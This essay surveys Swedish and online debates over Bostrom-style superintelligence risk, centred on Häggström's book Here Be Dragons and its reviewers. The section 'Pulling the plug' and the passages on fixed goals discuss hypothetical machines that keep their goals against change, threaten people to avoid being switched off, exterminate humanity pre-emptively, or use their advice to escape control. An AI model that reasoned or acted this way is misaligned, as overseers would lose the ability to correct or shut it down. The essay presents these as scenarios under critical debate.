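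I think Häggström had the better argument in this exchange, but it proved less than he might have wanted. Evolution found a path to the human brain, but this does not show that the path continues to something much better, or that people can follow it in a century. Häggström thought there was a good chance of a superintelligence before 2100, and he presented this as an intuition that differed from Husfeldt's.

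### The cost of copying a brain

Häggström also thought Husfeldt's remark about scaling was misleading, because in an essay about exponential growth it seemed to imply that the resources needed to emulate a brain grow exponentially with the brain's size. He expected them to grow linearly or as a low power of the brain's size. Husfeldt replied in the comments that he claimed neither that the growth was exponential nor that emulation was feasible.

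He then made a rough estimate, assuming that a brain has 10⁹ neurons and that the work grows as the square of that number, as it would if every neuron could affect every other. One step of the simulation would take 10¹⁸ operations, so a billion computers each doing a billion operations a second could run one step per second. If the brain runs at 100 steps a second, the simulation would need 100 billion computers. Even then, Husfeldt wrote, the simulated Einstein might only be able to drool.

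A commenter asked why the work should grow with the square of the number of neurons, since each neuron has only about 1,000 connections. Another said the human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. The following comparison assumes the same computers, 100 steps a second and one operation for each interaction.

| What the simulation counts | Operations per step | Computers needed |
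|---|---|---|
| Every pair among 10⁹ neurons (Husfeldt) | 10¹⁸ | 10¹¹ (100 billion) |
| Every pair among 10¹¹ neurons | 10²² | 10¹⁵ |
| Each of 10¹⁴ synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10⁷ (10 million) |

The linear estimate is 10,000 times smaller than Husfeldt's, although it is for a brain with 100 times as many neurons. It comes to 10¹⁶ operations a second, fewer than China's Tianhe-2, the fastest supercomputer of 2015, could perform. Husfeldt conceded that he had no reason for choosing the square. He had only wanted to show that a problem can be out of reach without being exponential.

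The correction does not resolve his other doubts. Nobody knew how to describe what a neuron does, let alone in a single operation per step, and nobody knew how to read the wiring from a real brain. One commenter suspected that finding the right wiring was a search through an enormous number of possibilities. The reply was that this looked much more like copying, which takes time in proportion to the size of the brain. That seems right if an instrument can measure the strength of every connection. Another reader pointed out that if it shows only which neurons are connected, someone still has to choose the strengths, which is the hard problem of training a neural network.

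### Machine learning and the Riemann hypothesis

Later events have tested Husfeldt's judgement that AI research was on an unlikely path to superintelligence. The field had turned from symbolic reasoning to statistical methods such as machine learning, which do not aim to build models of thought. A reader of Häggström's blog objected that researchers had switched because the statistical methods worked better. Häggström said he could not tell which approach was more promising. In 2013, Sumpter had gone further than Husfeldt. After someone suggested he visit a machine learning conference, he wrote that computer science was in many ways "in crisis at its lack of progress".

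By late 2026 Sumpter's remark looks plainly wrong, and Husfeldt's looks wrong too. The leading AI systems are neural networks, and engineers train them by literally following a gradient. They repeatedly calculate how a small change in each connection would affect the network's errors, then adjust all the connections slightly to reduce those errors. A network with a billion connections, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, and training goes through almost none of them. Engineers need only a good setting, although finding the best one is hard in the sense that worried Husfeldt.

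In his essay, Husfeldt had imagined putting requests to the program that describes Einstein's brain. His examples were "What is 5 + 5?", "Do you like Brahms?" and "Prove the Riemann hypothesis!" The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of it that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

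The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separately written programs had checked the reasoning.

Exhaustive search fails at 13 characters, but Claude and Alpöge produced a correct text of 17 million lines. Husfeldt's arithmetic was right, but very little follows from it about what a program can find once it has learned where to look. The proof also shows that machine learning can produce a system that helps do what no mathematician had managed in 167 years. Einstein had not managed it either, so a program that gave exactly the answers he would have given would have failed Husfeldt's third request.

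Alpöge wrote that he had set the direction, which was to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and had guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The proof also does not show that Claude is a superintelligence. Mathematics is only one field, and it may be unusually favourable because a computer can check an answer without asking anyone's opinion. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who expects the methods to work for anything people can definitely test, which he thinks includes making better AI. If he is right, the result makes an intelligence explosion more likely, but the proof itself does not establish that.

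A mathematician commenting on Häggström's blog in 2015 argued that even a superintelligence could not know a mathematical truth without being able, in principle, to explain it in ordinary mathematics. The evidence so far is consistent with this. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. An explanation that people can follow is taking longer. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein's working draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

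### Research worth doing even if Bostrom was wrong

Husfeldt wrote that if he was right about the library, a superintelligence deserved no more attention than overpopulation on Venus. But he admitted that he was betting the future of civilisation on the difficulty of a problem he could not define. He compared the situation to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the stakes are so high, and thought it might be wise to take Bostrom's concern seriously anyway.

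Husfeldt also saw research in the book that would be valuable in any case, such as how to express human values precisely enough for a program to follow them. This mattered even without superintelligence, because algorithms were already choosing people's news, setting their insurance premiums and filtering their possible spouses. He returned to such uses of existing technology in the IT University of Copenhagen's *Skal vi frygte kunstig intelligens?* ("Should we fear artificial intelligence?"), where he said he feared a society under total surveillance more than a robot apocalypse.

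Another example was verification, proving mathematically that a program behaves as it should. Husfeldt thought it might help to control a superintelligence, but warned that it was very hard even for short pieces of code. He cited Gödel's incompleteness theorem as showing that formal systems cannot reason about the behaviour of formal systems. That is too strong, since the theorem limits what such systems can prove but they can still prove a great deal. Two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof have themselves been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof.

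Husfeldt also suggested game theory, incentive design, and perhaps the computational complexity of AI itself once someone had defined the problems well enough. He guessed that Bostrom's book might change how the public saw the field. Researchers would then have to list general AI under "ethical considerations" instead of "goals" in their grant applications, which would create a reason to study the control problem.

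Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) revived the argument over prediction with *AI Dangers*, which criticised Bostrom and Häggström in a leading computer science magazine. Dubhashi summed up his and Lappin's view of the Singularity as "only a very distant logical possibility". Häggström (2017) answered that they had put the whole burden of proof on one side. He argued that someone with the opposite preference could just as well assume that superintelligence would arrive by 2100 until Dubhashi and Lappin proved that some obstacle, such as the need for exhaustive search, made it impossible.

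## Häggström's book Here Be Dragons and its reviewers

Häggström set out his case in *Here Be Dragons: Science, Technology and the Future of Humanity*, which Oxford University Press published in early 2016. He argued that scientific progress is not always good and that some advances could kill everyone. The dragons of the title are these existential risks. Häggström wanted far more research on which advances might pose them and how to prevent them.

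Besides AI, the book covers asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, nanotechnology and the remote chance that a physics experiment creates a black hole. Häggström opposes sending messages to alien civilisations, since nobody knows whether they are peaceful. He also discusses statistical method and how much the welfare of future people should count today.

Early reviewers mostly liked *Here Be Dragons*. In *Reaktioner på Here Be Dragons* ("Reactions to Here Be Dragons"), Häggström (2016) quoted New Scientist, which called the book "an essential provocation". He also quoted a friendly review by Dubhashi, who would attack his views in print a year later. Hanson complained about how the book described his work on the economics of copied minds, and Häggström thought the complaint partly justified. Häggström noted that he had not known any of the newspaper and magazine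 reviewers, but that the bloggers ranged from good friends to passing acquaintances, which might have affected their judgement.

Bostrom's colleague Anders Sandberg also reviewed the book favourably, disclosing that it discusses several of his papers, some of them critically. He recommended it as an introduction that aims at scope more than detail. He also pointed out that humanity can end only once, so nobody can estimate the risk by counting how often it has happened. Statisticians who treat probability as a degree of belief can still reason about the risk, but their results depend heavily on their initial assumptions.

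Lars Bergström reviewed *Here Be Dragons* in *Filosofisk tidskrift* in November 2016. Bergström (2016) called the book well written and thought-provoking but questioned nearly every step of its argument about AI.

### Intelligence and new means

Häggström defines general intelligence as the ability to solve many different kinds of problem quickly and efficiently. He rejects the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge who exchanges written messages with it can't tell it from a person. He argues that an intelligent machine might fail the test and that an unintelligent one might pass, since programs with canned sentences have fooled gullible judges. Bergström found this plausible.

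*Harbingers of Doom*, on the blog Debunking Denialism, argued that Häggström contradicts himself here. Elsewhere in the book, he rejects the American philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which Searle sits in a room and follows English instructions for answering Chinese notes with other Chinese notes. The people outside think they are talking to someone who knows Chinese, but Searle understands none of it. According to *Harbingers of Doom*, Häggström's dismissal of the canned sentences relies on the same argument. This seems wrong, because Häggström could dismiss the program for performing badly. Searle's room answers every note well, whereas a program with canned sentences breaks down once the judge asks something unexpected.

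The book also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who defines intelligence as the ability to use novel means to reach a goal. Bergström asked whether any program has this ability. A program can learn from its successes and mistakes, but only within its original instructions. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, might choose a move that nobody had played before, but Bergström asked whether it could think of something truly new, such as poisoning Kasparov's coffee. He also doubted that a machine could become more creative than Gödel or Einstein, and wondered how anyone would measure that.

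Ada Lovelace had made a similar objection in the nineteenth century, when she wrote that the credit for whatever a computing machine produces belongs to its programmer. Häggström (2023) answered her in *Are large language models intelligent?* with Turing's argument that no human is creative either by Lovelace's reasoning, because genes, upbringing and surroundings cause everything a person writes. Turing proposed instead to call someone creative if they produce something that nobody else had anticipated.

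By that standard, machines can now do what Bergström doubted they could do. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The coffee example is different because Deep Blue had information only about chess. Bergström acknowledged that Deep Blue was very specialised, and an AGI would by definition also know about coffee and people.

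### The experts on an intelligence explosion

Häggström concedes in the book, as Bergström pointed out, that most experts consider an intelligence explosion completely unrealistic. Häggström replied on his blog on 13 April 2016, seven months before the journal printed the review, and Bergström added the reply in a footnote. Häggström claimed that most of these experts, in computer science, mathematics and physics, had "never devoted a serious thought" to the question.

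That may well have been true, and an expert who has not considered a question has no special authority on it. But Häggström also relied on surveys of experts to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Debunking Denialism objected that AI researchers are not necessarily good at predicting technology, and that their field's predictions had been wrong for sixty years. If most experts have not thought about the question, their estimates of the date deserve little weight too.

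### Goals that do not change

Häggström follows Bostrom on final and instrumental goals, and holds that a machine's final goal stays fixed once the programmer has set it. Bergström doubted that ordinary intelligent people have final goals, and thought that any they do have change over time. He therefore saw little resemblance between people and such a machine.

In a September 2016 blog post answering the Australian writer Brett Hall, Häggström explained why a machine's goal would stay fixed. A paperclip machine deciding whether to switch to promoting human welfare would have only its present goal to judge by. It would keep that goal, because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

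Hall had expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to give up making paperclips for something worthier. Häggström thought this required four assumptions: that an objective morality exists, that it gives high priority to human welfare, that any sufficiently intelligent machine can discover it, and that the machine will then act on it. He was sceptical of the first, found the second naively human-centred, and considered the other two entirely unresolved.

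In a comment on his own series, the Debunking Denialism critic called this argument the moment when "Häggström is beyond rescue". He objected that millions of intelligent beings, namely people, change their goals. But the argument concerns a machine that changes its goal only by choice, whereas people's goals often change without any decision, through age, company or persuasion. Engineers might build an AI whose goals drift in the same way. That would refute the claim that goals stay fixed, but it would not make the machine safe, since nobody could predict what its goals would become.

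Another argument in the critique was that self-improvement uses resources the machine could have used to make paperclips, so a machine that strongly prefers its goal would never start improving itself. This holds only for a very impatient machine. If a factory makes 1,000 paperclips a day and stops for ten days to double its output, it loses 10,000 paperclips but makes up the loss ten days after restarting.

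Bergström remarked that only a rather stupid programmer would give a machine the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The Debunking Denialism critique argued that any beginner knows not to write an infinite loop, and that a real paperclip machine would have a daily quota. Häggström had anticipated part of this in a footnote to the book. The owner of a paperclip factory might sensibly give a moderately intelligent machine such a goal, he wrote, and engineers might then make the machine slightly more capable than intended, so that it begins to improve itself. A quota removes the simplest version of the problem, but not the version in which Bostrom's machine keeps recounting its million paperclips.

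Pinker put the objection more bluntly to Häggström in Brussels in 2017: "don't build such stupid systems!" In January 2019 Häggström answered on his blog that the literature on AI risk describes giving a machine safe goals as difficult and full of subtle traps. Häggström (2021), in *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument*, used the game Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a maze, to illustrate how differently a machine can solve a problem. An AI system had become better than people at these puzzles, apparently without learning that a box pushed into a corner is stuck for ever. He concluded that a machine might be able to take power without first acquiring common sense.

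A reader, Tobias Malm, raised a better objection in October 2016. He argued that if someone asks a superintelligent machine whether it can open the window, it will understand that the person wants the window open. It should also understand, he said, that a factory owner who asks for as many paperclips as possible wants to earn a living. Häggström replied that in the scenario the machine gets its goal before it is superintelligent. By the time it can understand what the owner meant, it has no reason to act on it. Malm said this made the scenario much more reasonable. Häggström also told him that Bostrom's theory was not a certain truth.

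### Pulling the plug

Häggström calls it terribly naive to think that people could control a superintelligence. Many people have suggested unplugging the machine, and Häggström answers that it could prevent this by threatening terrible punishments. Bergström was not convinced, because the threats would mean nothing once it was unplugged. He conceded that things might happen too fast for anyone to notice the danger, but argued that the machine would not need threats in that case. He added that a prisoner can be much more intelligent than the guard who controls him.

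Bergström seems right about the threats, unless the machine has already arranged for something to happen after it is switched off. But the book does not depend on them. In a passage that Häggström quoted on his blog, the machine works out that people may try to stop it and exterminates them as a precaution, before they have begun to organise. The machine would need the means to kill everyone while people still trust it, and the passage does not explain how it would get those means.

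The example of the prisoner shows that intelligence alone does not give anyone power, but it is less reassuring about a machine that people want to use. A guard can keep a prisoner locked up without taking his advice, whereas the owners of a superintelligence would want to act on its advice, and Bostrom worried that it could use this to get out. Prison guards also have long experience of what human prisoners can do. Bergström himself thought it might matter how much more intelligent than people a machine could become.

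### A machine that only follows orders

Bergström argued that a robot's program determines everything it does, and that the robot's only "final goal" is to follow the program's instructions. When the robot chooses an instrumental goal, it does so because the program specifies either that goal or a random choice among certain options. He concluded that the robot just obeys orders and that no particular intelligence seems to be involved.

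Bergström then granted most of what Häggström required for his argument. He said that such a robot, whether or not it is intelligent, might run amok by modifying itself or building other robots, and that he did not know how anyone could rule this out. He added that dangerous machines are nothing new.

Häggström's best illustration of the same point came in 2017, in a reply to the American science writer Michael Shermer, who had argued that computers lack the emotions they would need to attack us. Häggström pointed out that a heat-seeking missile turns left without any aggression when a warm vehicle is ahead to the left, and whether the missile really has a goal makes no difference to the people in the vehicle.

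Searle had also dismissed the idea that superintelligent computers might rise up and kill us by themselves. Häggström disputed this in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, a post on his publisher's blog. He thought Searle had confused intelligence (what a machine can do) with consciousness (what it feels like to be one).

Bergström and Häggström argued about the Chinese room for years, mostly by email. Häggström suggested that in the version where Searle has memorised the instructions, Searle's body might house two minds, one that knows only English and one that knows only Chinese. Bergström answered that he could play chess like a grandmaster if a grandmaster stood beside him and told him the moves, but that nobody would say one of his selves was a grandmaster. In January 2022 Häggström explained that he had no firm view on whether the second mind would be conscious,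 and claimed only that Searle had not ruled it out. Whether it would be conscious matters for functionalism, but doesn't affect how dangerous AI could be.

### Whether humanity ought to survive

The philosopher Derek Parfit held that the difference between nobody surviving and 1 per cent of humanity surviving is far greater than the difference between 1 per cent and everyone, because the survivors could have a vast number of descendants. This reasoning perhaps implies that we should spend nearly everything we have on preventing extinction. Bergström noted that Häggström seems to accept the argument but resists this conclusion, which might demand too much of people now alive.

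Economists often avoid the conclusion by discounting, which means giving future welfare less weight the further away it is. At 3 per cent a year, welfare today counts about 2.6 million times as much as welfare 500 years from now, so extinction in the distant future hardly matters. Häggström opposes this kind of discounting, but he concedes that without any, we might have to reduce our own welfare to a minimum for the sake of later generations. Bergström found it easy to understand why Häggström wavered.

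Bergström then asked how Häggström knew that human survival was desirable. Häggström does not believe in objective moral truths, because he sees no empirical evidence for them. But he also accepts Hume's law, that nobody can derive moral conclusions from empirical facts alone, so he should not expect such evidence even if moral truths exist. Bergström asked whether Häggström, a mathematician, had empirical evidence for objective truths in mathematics. He added that evolution may explain why most people want humanity to survive but does not show that they are right, and asked whether people should perhaps vote on the question.

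Bergström has a point about the evidence, but people can work to prevent extinction without believing in objective values, just as parents can protect their children without a theory of ethics. His other argument is harder to answer. He argued that if conscious, far happier robots replaced us, our extinction might be no more of a catastrophe than that of the Neanderthals. On a view that counts only happiness, he wrote, this would be a good outcome ("bingo").

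Häggström had considered this possibility in October 2015, in a blog exchange with the physicist Ulf Danielsson. If the robots that replaced us were not conscious, he would regard the result as a wasted universe. If they could experience far more beauty, love or well-being than people can, he thought one could argue that their future would be better than one in which humanity flourished, though he hesitated to accept this. The two men therefore agreed more than the review suggests, and both thought the value of such a future would depend on whether the machines were conscious.

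### The series on Debunking Denialism

The longest critique of the book was a series of ten posts by the blogger emilskeptic on Debunking Denialism, published from March 2016 to January 2017. The blog's *Harbingers of Doom* (2016) opened with the question of whether the book was the latest of many doomsday prophecies based on faulty logic and pseudoscience, or something in between.

One of the Debunking Denialism reviewer's main charges about AI was that Häggström made a "crucial contradiction" about Moore's law. Häggström calls the law a nice piece of curve-fitting that may fail at any time, but later cites it as data that make the study of an intelligence explosion scientific. This isn't quite a contradiction, since a past trend can be evidence without being a law of nature. The reviewer was more convincing when he observed that chip companies had used Moore's law as a target, which helped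 to make it come true.

Häggström had called it insane to think that human intelligence is the highest possible. The critique replied that computers may not be able to surpass it by much either, or that nobody may be able to build ones that do. It also argued against the orthogonality thesis with the example of a bacterium, which cannot have the goal of learning poetry. This is a fair exception, but Bostrom claimed only that *almost* any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. His argument requires that very intelligent machines can have simple goals, and the bacterium example does not contradict that.

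In the comments, emilskeptic admitted that the AI instalment would be by far the weakest in the series, because he did not know the subject very well. In the last instalment, he praised the book's chapter on climate change, its reply to Searle, its treatment of discounting and its criticism of statistical arguments that doomsday is near. He complained that the book had many factual errors and that Häggström put too much trust in writers he admired, but called it decent and well worth reading. Häggström appears not to have answered the series.

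### Later positions

Reviewing the Swedish translation of *Superintelligence*, Bergström (2019) returned to the subject and argued that if a superintelligence does something stupid, the programmer is to blame, so the programmer is the real danger. Even if someone found a program that made a superintelligence safe, people would still have to control every AI researcher, which is probably impossible. This adds to Bostrom's warning rather than weakening it, because people would need to know how to build a safe machine and also stop everyone else from building an unsafe one.

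He also asked why a program at the human level would begin to improve itself. A calculator is not curious and only solves the problems people give it, and he thought the same would be true of an AGI. He said he had tried and failed to understand Bostrom's answer. The simplest answer is that people will ask it to, because a company that owns a program as good as its own engineers has a strong reason to use it to develop the next version.

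In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, published the same year, Häggström (2019) examined four difficulties for the theory of machine goals that he had been defending. They included the possibility of objective moral truths and the messiness of human motivation, both of which had come up in the arguments over his book. He found the criticisms "far from conclusive", but called the theory tentative and wrote that it needed more rigorous foundations. He also regarded it as the only framework available for predicting what a superintelligence would want.

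He sounded more urgent at a symposium in Lund on 13 May 2025. Häggström (2025), in *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* ("AI is humanity's greatest question of destiny"), said he respected the claims of other issues, such as climate change, but had come to see AI as the largest and most urgent. In 2014 he had refused to put a date on the breakthrough, but now he wanted people to take seriously the view that superintelligence might be only years away. He cited the evaluation group METR, which had measured the programming tasks AI could complete by how long they take a human expert. The length of these tasks had grown from a few seconds in 2019 to about an hour, doubling every seven months.

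The lecture also described how people could lose control without a machine outwitting a guard. For some years after Deep Blue's victory, a person working with a chess program could beat a program playing alone. By the late 2010s, the person no longer made a difference. Häggström described a recent study in which doctors who used an AI system made less accurate diagnoses than the system did by itself. If that became normal, a doctor would still be formally responsible for decisions but would have good reason not to interfere. He feared that competition would remove people from decisions in this way throughout society, until they could no longer influence the future.

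He called for an emergency brake on the most powerful systems to give researchers time to solve the control problem. He admitted that the race between companies, and between the United States and China, would make this difficult. He asked his audience to help mobilise public opinion.
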